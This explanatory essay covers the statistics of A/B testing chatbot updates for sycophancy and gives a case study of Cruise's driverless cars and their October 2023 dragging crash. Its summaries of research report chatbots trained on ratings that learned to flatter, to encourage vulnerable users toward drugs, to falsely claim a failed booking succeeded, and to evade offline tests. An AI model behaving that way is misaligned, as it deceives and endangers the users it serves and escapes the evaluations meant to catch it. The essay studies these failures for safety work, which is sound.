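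Even two groups using the same version would rarely get exactly the same score, so the company has to calculate in advance how many conversations it needs. It usually accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size (the power). *Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool for planning A/B tests, uses the same settings.

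For these percentages, Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a rule of thumb that is common in universities and industry. When the outcome is a simple yes or no, it becomes:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

In this formula, n is the number of conversations each group needs, p is the share of conversations with the outcome, and d is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. Both p and d are proportions, so one percentage point is 0.01. The number 16 comes from the significance level and the power. A standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. A 5 per cent significance level corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, and 80 per cent power adds another 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.84. Doubling that, because both groups vary, gives 15.68, which rounds up to 16.

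Suppose 10 per cent of rated conversations get a thumbs-up and the company wants to detect a rise to 11 per cent. Then p is 0.1, d is 0.01, and each group needs 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0001 = 14,400 rated conversations. Many users never rate anything, and if only one conversation in 50 received a rating, each group would need 720,000 conversations to collect that many ratings.

Suppose the company wants to know whether the new version more often validates something harmful, such as a user's decision to stop taking medication, and that the old version does this in 0.1 per cent of conversations and the new one in 0.2 per cent. Because the rate doubles, p should be the midpoint of the two rates, 0.0015. In the thumbs-up example, using the midpoint would have made little difference, raising the answer to about 15,000. With d at 0.001, each group needs about 24,000 conversations. On average, the old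 version would then produce 24 harmful conversations and the new one 48.

A service as large as ChatGPT could easily supply 48,000 conversations, but someone has to label them. An automated grader can do most of the labelling, but small errors matter when the outcome is rare. If a grader catches every harmful conversation but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the flagged share rises from about 1.1 to 1.2 per cent. Detecting that difference takes about 185,000 conversations per group, nearly eight times as many as with error-free labelling.

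An A/B test cannot measure an outcome that nobody labels, however many users it includes, and this was OpenAI's situation with sycophancy. A test with ten million users in each group would measure the thumbs-up rate very precisely but still produce no figure for harmful validation.

### Effects that take longer than the test

Companies have good reason to keep A/B tests short, because a test that runs longer than necessary takes up users whom another team could have studied. Spotify runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and 58 of its teams ran 520 of them on the home screen of its mobile app in 2025, according to Spotify's *sample size*.

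However, the formula only gives the amount of data a company needs on the outcome it chose. A popular chatbot might collect 14,400 ratings in a few hours, but a user may take weeks to become dependent on it or act on its bad advice. A thumbs-up also records what someone thought right after reading an answer, and they may change their mind later.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They found users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and then come back to tell it they regretted doing so, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Other users presumably regretted sending a message but never told Claude, and if they had given the draft a thumbs-up, that rating still counted in its favour.

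Memory is another reason a chatbot's behaviour may change with use. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that this happened broadly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta later measured a similar effect in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a chatbot and sent them to 14 models. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points.

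That experiment gave the models the whole profile at once, so it does not show sycophancy growing over weeks. But a memory feature collects this kind of information gradually, so a short A/B test may end before a new version has collected much.

The public noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery almost at once, so a longer test would probably not have been the most useful remedy.

### Averages and small groups

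An average can look good even when a few users fare badly, as happened with the new Bing. Sharma and colleagues searched the Claude conversations for what they called severe reality distortion potential, such as when the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information. They found it in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis.

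The risk also varied by subject. The researchers found moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. An average over all conversations therefore gives a lot of weight to programming, where the risk is low.

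These are estimates of potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and thought the true figure was probably higher. Claude itself did most of the grading, in a study led from within Anthropic. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

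Thumbs-up ratings are a poor way to find such rare cases. In the earlier example, harmful validation rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of conversations. If each additional harmful conversation means one fewer thumbs-up for the new version, the approval rate falls from 10 to 9.9 per cent, and detecting this takes 1.44 million rated conversations per group. If other users like the new version slightly more, their extra thumbs-ups cancel out the fall.

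A company can detect a change more easily by separately analysing the conversations where it expects trouble. If the new version raised the 8 per cent figure for relationships and lifestyle to 10 per cent, labelling about 3,300 of these conversations per group would be enough to detect the change.

A small group of users can also shift the average rating in favour of harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Only 2 per cent of them gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. After training, the chatbot encouraged those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

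Suppose an update raises the thumbs-up rate among the susceptible 2 per cent of users from 10 to 60 per cent and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The overall rate in an A/B test would rise from 10 to 11 per cent, the same improvement that the first example was designed to detect. The company would judge the update a success, although the whole gain came from encouraging one user in 50 to do something harmful.

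Offline evaluation might not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues put the trained chatbot through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and it scored no differently from the original model. The tests did not contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers made the susceptible ones easy to spot by including hints in their background information that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed this information, which suggests that other cues were enough. The study shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often this happens in a commercial product.

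### Approval that rises because of the fault

In another of these simulations, users asked a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to lie and say that the booking had succeeded. Users could not see the failed attempt, so they were satisfied and gave better ratings.

Flattery can raise approval in a similar way, since the person giving the rating is also the person being flattered. Researchers had evidence of this well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. The researchers used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and calculated how well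 each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

The same researchers then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions, pairing answers that corrected and explained the mistake with answers that agreed with it convincingly. Five crowd workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. These workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so their choices are weak evidence of what a user who held them would choose.

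In later experiments, researchers asked people about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two studies with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third study, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

In the most realistic of the three, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was told to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, the other as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair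 the relationship.

Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9 per cent higher than the other group did, and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. These outcomes resemble those that favoured the April update. A company that ran this experiment as an A/B test and measured only quality and return visits would have chosen the version that left people more stubborn.

The study compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so part of the gap may reflect how much people dislike being told they are wrong. Two versions of a commercial chatbot would usually differ much less than these did. All the participants were in the United States, and they reported what they intended to do rather than what they did.

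The Claude study offers some support from ordinary use. Conversations that the researchers flagged for moderate or severe potential harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. This is only a correlation, and people who ask a chatbot to confirm their beliefs may give more positive ratings in general.

Newer work suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than these results imply, and that much of this preference is harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers in three collections of human comparisons, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which they chose the less validating one.

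| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three, the two answers were most often equally validating. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when a user had stated a fact correctly. People who prefer a chatbot that confirms a true statement are not asking for flattery, so a rise in approval does not by itself indicate a problem.

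Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to an A/B test because its participants were real users voting for the answers they liked. These users also had by far the strongest preference for validation when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The overall gap in Chatbot Arena grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes of the conversation rose from low to high. For a company testing a chatbot on the public, these results are a more relevant warning than the small gap among annotators recruited to represent diverse values.

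Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy, either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before training on people's preferences, the models were already at least 92 per cent as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. None of the models learned from the live ratings of millions of users, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's explanation of its update.

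An A/B test shows little about sycophancy when both versions are flattering, as with the April update and the version that OpenAI restored. Cheng and colleagues asked 11 models about disputes in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and on average the models took that person's side in 51 per cent of cases. An A/B test between two such models could show no difference in sycophancy, even if it measured sycophancy perfectly.

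### What A/B tests do better than expert testers

A few testers' impressions are still a poor substitute for an A/B test. Suppose ten testers each have 50 conversations with a new model that gives a harmful answer in 0.2 per cent of them. The chance that at least one tester sees such an answer is about 63 per cent. With the old model, at 0.1 per cent, it would be about 39 per cent. The testers could therefore find a harmful answer in the old model and none in the new one, even though the new one is worse. They can improve their chances by deliberately provoking the model, but then they learn what it can do and not how often it does it in ordinary use.

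Testers' tastes can also differ from users'. The three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared show how much a judgment can depend on who makes it. Model designers may think an answer is too warm when a grieving user would find it kind. Random assignment avoids relying on testers' tastes, and it works for thousands of people with needs that testers would never think of.

Testers can also miss convincing mistakes. A tester who knows how a chatbot should sound may know little about medicine or law, and could approve a confident wrong answer, as the crowd workers sometimes did.

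Staff can also use an A/B test to follow up a tester's doubts. If they can work out what the troubling answers have in common, they can label that feature in a sample of conversations and compare how often it appears in each version. Otherwise, they still have to decide how much weight to give the tester's doubts alongside the ratings, and Bayes' rule offers a way to do that.

### Guardrail metrics

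A company can build some of this protection into the test itself with a guardrail metric, an outcome that must not get worse, however much the main outcome improves. For a chatbot, it might be the share of conversations in which the model validates a delusion, or the share of distressed users who receive dangerous advice. The company sets the limit before the test starts and does not release the new version if it breaches that limit.

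A guardrail requires somebody to measure the harmful outcome, which is otherwise invisible, and prevents a higher thumbs-up rate from compensating for it. With a guardrail for sycophancy, OpenAI's leaders might have had a measurement to weigh against the good ratings in April 2025, rather than only testers' impressions.

A guardrail can still give false reassurance if the test is too small. With 2,400 conversations per group instead of 24,000, a doubling in the rate of harmful conversations from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent means about two in one group and five in the other. The test would usually find no significant difference, and a hurried team could read this as proof of safety. Under a stricter rule, the new version passes only if the results rule out an increase larger than the company has agreed to accept, so too little data delays the launch.

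Each added guardrail raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company checks 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 64 per cent even when nothing has got worse. Staff who see an alarm in most tests will soon learn to ignore the alarms. The company can demand stronger evidence for each outcome, which requires data from more conversations, or repeat the test for any outcome that raised an alarm.

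The limit should also be an absolute ceiling, because requiring only that each version be no worse than the last would let small increases add up over several updates.

Sycophancy is difficult to measure because agreeing with a user is often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had their automated grader assess whether the user's claim was valid before deciding whether the model should have challenged it. The grader matched the majority view of three human judges on 275 of 299 examples, or 92 per cent. That is accurate enough to compare models on messages written to provoke sycophancy. In ordinary conversations, where harmful validation might occur once in a thousand, a grader that was wrong 8 per cent of the time could produce far more false flags than real ones, so people would have to check the flags.

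A company can set a guardrail only for a fault that someone has thought of. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before April 2025, so they could have set a guardrail for it. For a fault that nobody has yet described, a tester's unease may be the only evidence before launch.

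## A known hazard accepted on a risk estimate: Cruise, children and construction pits

Employees of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had described two faults in writing and estimated how often they might cause a crash. The cars could not reliably tell children from adults, and they struggled to detect large holes in the road. Cruise kept running the cars on the streets without drivers, and later defended itself by citing an estimate that a car might hit a child once in 300 million miles.

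### What Cruise's employees had written

The Intercept, an American news site, published extracts from Cruise's internal safety materials on 6 November 2023. By then Cruise had halted its driverless service, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October. But The Daily Beast, summarising the investigation in *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, pointed out that Cruise had known about the faults while the service was running.

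Cruise called children "small VRUs" in its documents. A VRU, or vulnerable road user, is a person on the road without a vehicle's protection. According to The Intercept, Cruise had no high-precision classifier for small VRUs, meaning software that could reliably distinguish children from other pedestrians. Its cars had also encountered few children, so employees had very few events from which to estimate the risk. For example, they lacked data on children who suddenly leave an adult's side or fall over in the road.

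Assessing one simulated encounter, employees wrote that "we can't rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child". In a test drive, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its side mirror at 28 miles per hour. The materials also mention Cruise's goal of matching an average ride-hail driver, which it had not met.

These findings differ in strength. A careful tester might write "can't rule out" about almost any unclear simulation result, and the phrase doesn't indicate how likely a collision was. The dummy test was a single event, but engineers knew the speed, the target and the part of the car that hit it, so they could repeat the test until they understood the failure.

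### Detecting a child, recognising one and slowing down

To drive carefully around a child, a driverless car has to perceive its surroundings, predict what might happen, plan a safe path and then carry out the manoeuvre. Cruise (2022) described this sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses ride-hailing and charter passenger services.

The car's perception system detects a child when it registers that something is standing at the kerb, and classifies the child when it labels that object as a child rather than an adult or a traffic cone. The label matters because a child is more likely than an adult to run into the road without looking. A car that has the right label can slow down or leave a wider gap before the child moves. If it has only detected a pedestrian, it can still brake once the child moves, but it may be going too fast to stop.

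Suppose a child runs out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. From 17 miles per hour, the car stops in about 8 metres and misses the child. From 28 miles per hour, it needs more than 17 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 23 miles per hour. The sensors work equally well in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the car had slowed down in advance.

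In Cruise's defence, its spokesperson Erik Moser told TheStreet, a financial news site, that there was "a really big, important distinction between detecting and classification" and that "we were always detecting children and pedestrians". He said a car that detected an obstruction would avoid it before working out what it was. His comments appear in Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* (2023).

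Moser also said that the incidents all came from tests and simulations Cruise ran as a preventive measure, not from driving on public roads, and that the company had already made fixes for each scenario. He added that the car in the dummy test was moving faster than Cruise was allowed to drive on any road. Cruise said its driverless cars had always performed better than a human benchmark and that it had its lowest tolerance for risk where children were concerned, but it would not share the underlying data.

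Parts of this defence are sound. Safety testing is supposed to find faults, and a company that simulates children running into the road will produce more alarming documents than one that doesn't. Avoiding any detected object is also a sensible basic rule for a car that will sometimes meet things it can't identify.

However, the distinction between detecting and classifying fits the dummy test poorly, because the car detected the dummy and still hit it. Cruise also conceded to The Intercept that in simulations that summer its cars had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the side of the road. Cruise said it had fixed this fault and had seen it only in testing, but losing track of a child is a failure of detection and contradicts Moser's "always".

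Moser's claim about speed appears to be wrong as a general statement about the roads Cruise used in 2023, though he may have had an earlier permit or a particular kind of street in mind. The car in the test was doing 28 miles per hour. Cruise wrote in its December 2022 filing that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved driverless operation at up to 35 miles per hour. Even the narrower permit of June 2022 allowed 30 miles per hour in clear weather at night, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, another DeepLearning.AI news item.

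Regulators have since considered caution separately from detection. In January 2026 a car belonging to Waymo, Cruise's former rival, hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits a Child Near an Elementary School in Santa Monica*, Waymo said the child came out from behind a tall SUV and its car braked hard, from about 17 miles per hour to 6. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, said she reported minor injuries.

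By that account, the car detected the child and reacted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, still opened an investigation. EVMagz reported that the agency was examining whether the car had been appropriately cautious given the children, crossing guards and double-parked vehicles nearby. Drivers who see those conditions outside a school are expected to slow down before a child appears in the car's path.

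### One collision in 300 million miles

Moser also told The Intercept that, based on an assessment that summer of how the cars performed on the road, a potential collision with a child could occur once every 300 million miles. In the part of his statement that Electrek reprinted, he added that Cruise had since improved on that figure and that "there have been no on-road collisions with children".

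The clean record is reassuring only if Cruise had driven far enough to expect a collision. If collisions happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Statisticians usually ask which rates would make a clean record very unlikely, with a chance below 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so the highest rate that is still plausible is:

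r = 3/n

This is an upper 95 per cent confidence limit, and it is a quick way to check what risk estimate a given driving distance can support.

| Miles driven without hitting a child | Rate the record can support |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Fewer than one per 333,000 miles |
| 5 million | Fewer than one per 1.7 million miles |
| 100 million | Fewer than one per 33 million miles |
| 900 million | Fewer than one per 300 million miles |

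In October 2023, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor who studies driverless-car safety, estimated the total at about 5 million miles per company in San Francisco. The same slide of his presentation to the city's transport authority said that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles (Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*). To support its figure from the collision record alone, Cruise would have needed to drive 180 times those 5 million miles without hitting a child.

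The record is also consistent with much worse rates. If Cruise's cars hit a child once every 300 million miles on average, they would have had a 98 per cent chance of covering 5 million miles without hitting one. If they hit a child ten times as often, once every 30 million miles, the chance would still be 85 per cent.

Cruise's figure must therefore have come from a model, even if the model used observations from the road. Engineers normally estimate the risk of rare accidents this way, because measuring it directly would mean waiting for enough accidents to happen. A typical model breaks the collision into steps that happen more often and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if a child enters a car's path once in 100,000 miles and the car fails to avoid one such child in 3,000, the estimate is one collision in 300 million miles.

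The second of those numbers is hard to establish. In 5 million miles, a fleet would meet only 50 such children. By the same 3/n rule, it would take 9,000 encounters without a collision to show that the car fails less than once in 3,000. Nearly all of those encounters would have to come from simulations or test tracks, so the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated children are. Cruise's employees had written that they lacked data on children's less predictable behavior, which is the behavior most likely to make a car fail.

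Errors in the steps also multiply. If a model has three steps and each estimate is three times too low, the true rate is 27 times higher than the model's estimate, or about one collision in 11 million miles. The steps may not be independent either, because one fault can affect two of them. For example, a car that fails to recognise a child is more likely to be driving too fast when the child runs out.

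Cruise could have justified its figure by publishing the range of uncertainty and showing that the simulations matched test-track results with dummies. It could also have checked the model against near misses. A model that predicts one collision in 300 million miles also predicts how often a car will brake hard for a child or pass one too closely. Such events are common enough to count in 5 million miles, and finding far more of them than predicted would show that the model was too optimistic.

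Cruise could count pedestrian incidents from its cars' recordings, but outsiders had very little data. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2023 because of four incidents, two of which had come to light through videos on Reddit. One video shows a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children are slowly crossing. The agency wrote that the total number of relevant pedestrian incidents was "unknown", according to 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*. NHTSA's online complaint form required the car's identification number, which is usually printed inside the door frame, where a pedestrian can't read it.

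The crosswalk video shows that a near miss involving children could happen on a public road, and Cruise's count of collisions does not include near misses. The video does not show that the software had mistaken children for adults, since it should have stopped for adults too.

### Safer on average

Cruise based its claim to outperform human drivers on its first million driverless miles. It reported 54 per cent fewer collisions than a human benchmark, and 73 per cent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. According to the internal materials, Cruise did not match an average ride-hail driver. Both findings could be true, because the internal one may have come from a stricter comparison or a different measure, such as behaviour around children.

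An overall figure of this kind can hide a rise in one type of accident. For example, human drivers might have 100 collisions over a certain distance, one of which injures a child. A driverless fleet that has 46 collisions over the same distance, two of which injure children, has 54 per cent fewer collisions overall but twice as many that injure children.

Koopman had warned about this before Cruise began carrying paying passengers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which he co-wrote, advises companies to check whether vulnerable road users face a higher risk before setting a safety target. A later paper of his, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), lists negligence and the transfer of risk from one group to another among the reasons why being safer than a human driver on average is not enough.

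Some people would accept a transfer of risk if it saved enough lives in total. That argument needs evidence of a large overall benefit, and one million miles of driving was too little to show one for deaths or serious injuries. The argument is also stronger for risks that nobody knows how to reduce. Cruise knew that its cars needed a better way to recognise children, and it could have kept human drivers in them until it had one.

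### Construction pits

Holes in the road are hard for a driverless car to detect because nothing sticks up for its sensors to register. The edge of a pit may look like a shadow or new asphalt, so the car may have to rely on the cones and barriers around it. According to The Intercept, Cruise had known for well over a year that its cars had trouble with large pits, including those with workers inside.

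Cruise employees estimated that, with its fleet at the time, a car would drive into an empty construction pit about once a year and into one with people in it about once every four years. These rates would grow in proportion to the fleet's size if each car drove the same distance on similar streets and nobody fixed the fault.

| Fleet | Empty pits per year | Occupied pits per year | Chance of at least one occupied pit within a year |
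|---|---|---|---|
| Size at the time of the estimate | 1 | 0.25 | 22 per cent |
| Three times as large | 3 | 0.75 | 53 per cent |
| Ten times as large | 10 | 2.5 | 92 per cent |

General Motors had been expecting Cruise's annual revenue to rise from $106 million to $1 billion by 2025, according to Fortune (2023). If revenue per car stayed the same, the fleet would have grown about ninefold, and a car would have driven into a pit with people in it roughly every five months. This projection is rough, since new cities might have more or less roadwork than the old ones, but Cruise could have made it from its own figures.

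Cruise's estimate for pits is more troubling than its estimate for children. If the rate of one in 300 million miles is right, a small fleet will probably never hit a child. But based on the pit estimate, Cruise expected to put workers in danger within a few years even if its fleet did not grow. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that rarity alone does not make such a risk tolerable, because many rare events with severe consequences are still unacceptable.

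The Intercept viewed a video in which a Cruise car drove towards a pit with several workers inside and stopped abruptly, apparently within inches of them. In August 2023, another Cruise car got stuck in wet concrete, according to Axios' *Robotaxis face challenges amid expansion in San Francisco* (2023). Wet concrete is a different hazard from an open pit, but both require a car to recognise that a flat-looking stretch of road will not hold it.

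Moser replied that Cruise had been working on construction zones for several years and had improved its detection of cones. Its cars were to avoid sites with digging altogether and call for remote help immediately. Avoiding the sites is a good remedy if the company knows where they are, but a utility crew can open a hole in a street within an hour. A car that arrives before anyone has updated the map still has to recognise the cones.

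### Fewer cars by day and help from a distance

While Cruise lacked a good classifier for children, it relied on running fewer cars during the day, when more children are out, and on human workers to identify children that the software could not.

California Globe (2023) reported that in August 2023 Cruise had 300 cars on the streets of San Francisco at night and 100 during the day. Suppose a car meets ten times as many children per mile by day as by night. Cruise's schedule would then lead to about 40 per cent fewer encounters with children than running 200 cars at all hours. But doubling the fleet on the same schedule would more than cancel that reduction.

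Running fewer cars by day also doesn't make each car any better at recognising children, so a child who does meet one is no safer. It even slows work on a fix, because a fleet that drives mostly at night collects little data on children. Meanwhile, Cruise was seeking more daytime business. In a December 2022 filing, it asked for permission to carry paying passengers at all hours, and the commission agreed on 10 August 2023.

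Eight days later Cruise cut its daytime fleet to 50 cars and its nighttime fleet to 150, because the DMV had asked it to halve its active fleet while the agency investigated recent "concerning incidents" (Mission Local, 2023). The cut also lowered the risk to children, but the DMV had requested it for other reasons, and the ratio of night to day cars stayed the same.

The use of human workers is harder to assess because The Intercept does not specify exactly when they identified the children. If they labelled recordings after a drive, their work could help Cruise estimate the risk and train a classifier, but not protect a child in front of a car. If they watched live video, they could protect a child only when they had enough time to react.

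Cruise published figures on its live remote assistance that November. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, wrote that cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, as Gizmodo (2023) reported. According to a CNBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, remote workers answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds, and Cruise had about one worker for every 15 to 20 cars.

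Three seconds is quick for a car waiting at a blocked junction, but at 28 miles per hour a car covers about 38 metres in that time, and the worker still has to look at the picture and respond. This is too slow for a child who runs out from between parked cars. It could work for schoolchildren seen from far away if the car requested help as soon as it detected several small figures, but a car that had mistaken them for adults might not request it.

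The workers also had limited time. By Cruise's figures, each worker covered 15 to 20 cars, and each car needed help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. That help would take up 30 to 80 per cent of a worker's shift, and at the high end it would leave little room for a second car that needed help at the same moment. Vogt said Cruise was deliberately overstaffed because its fleet was small, and that a larger fleet would need fewer workers per car. That may be true for ordinary requests, but each car would also get less human attention as the fleet met more children.

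Cruise was more open about how often its cars needed remote guidance than the industry later became. When Senator Markey's office asked seven companies for this figure, all of them refused to disclose it.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor and engineer at the University of South Carolina, told The Intercept that it was deeply irresponsible of Cruise's managers to authorise driverless operation while publicly presenting the cars as reasonably safe. His criticism of the company's public claims is easier to support than his criticism of the authorisation. In its 2022 filing, Cruise assured the commission that it had designed policies to minimise risk for residents, including vulnerable road users. That assurance did not mention that the cars had trouble recognising children.

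Whether it was irresponsible to keep driving depends partly on what the managers knew about the quality of their estimates. The published accounts do not name the person who accepted the risk or show how that person weighed it. Moser replied that no vehicle, with or without a human driver, has zero risk of a collision, which is true, but Smith had not demanded zero risk.

In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman suggests that companies should reconsider running unfinished technology without a safety driver, a trained person in the car who can take over. A safety driver can tell a child from an adult and an open pit from a shadow without waiting three seconds for a connection. But companies would have to pay a driver for every car on the road, which removes much of the commercial reason for a driverless taxi. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits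 on 24 October 2023, the company could still operate there with a safety driver aboard.

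## Whether Cruise's known weaknesses caused the October 2023 dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The crash, which led California to suspend Cruise's driverless permits, did not involve a child or a construction pit.

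Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines and disputes some of their reasoning. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

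### The crash second by second

In this timeline, zero is the moment when the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car detects the woman and correctly classifies her as a pedestrian | Slowing for a red light |
| −7.9 | She enters the far crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her | 15 mph |
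| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | It begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

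The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. But California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that rule. The extra speed also left less time to react if something unexpected happened. For example, she might have noticed the Nissan and run back into the Cruise car's path.

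Exponent's own figures suggest that the Cruise car could have avoided the collision by reacting when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, although Exponent concluded that even then the collision "may not have been avoidable". It calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have stopped the car in time. No real system reacts instantly, so it would be harsh to blame Cruise for missing that chance alone. But the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before she landed, when the Cruise car was roughly 23 metres from the point of impact. After a one-second delay, it would still have had about 15 metres, enough to stop with less than a third of the braking force of an emergency stop.

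A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent estimated that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and just over another second to brake to a stop from this speed. This supports Cruise's view that its car did no worse than a person up to the impact. However, companies commonly promote driverless cars for their sensors and fast reactions. Koopman objects that Exponent compared the car with a highly capable robot at some points in the sequence and with an ordinary human at others, depending on what the car had just done.

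Exponent's comparison with human drivers was much less favourable to the car after it hit her. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Why the car hit her and then drove on

The first failure was that the software did not account for collisions between other road users. Almost five seconds before impact, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were already consistent with a crash, but it checked only whether either path would interfere with the Cruise car's route. It apparently had no way to represent one road user hitting another, or to work out where the injured person might end up.

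Cruise's staff thought it unreasonable to expect this. Officials from California's DMV asked about it the day after it happened, and two Cruise executives later agreed that the scenario was an "insane hypothetical", according to the blogger Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

The car then lost track of the woman. Its software recognised her only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan, and last did so 0.3 seconds before impact. The car braked hard for an unidentified object in the lane, because Cruise had sensibly programmed its cars to treat such objects as possible pedestrians. But Koopman argues that when another vehicle has just hit someone a few feet away, a car should assume that the person is still nearby, even if it no longer detects them.

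Blocked sensors caused the next error. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated its severity, partly from the type of object and the side of the car it had hit. To find the side, the software looked up where the object had been just before impact. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

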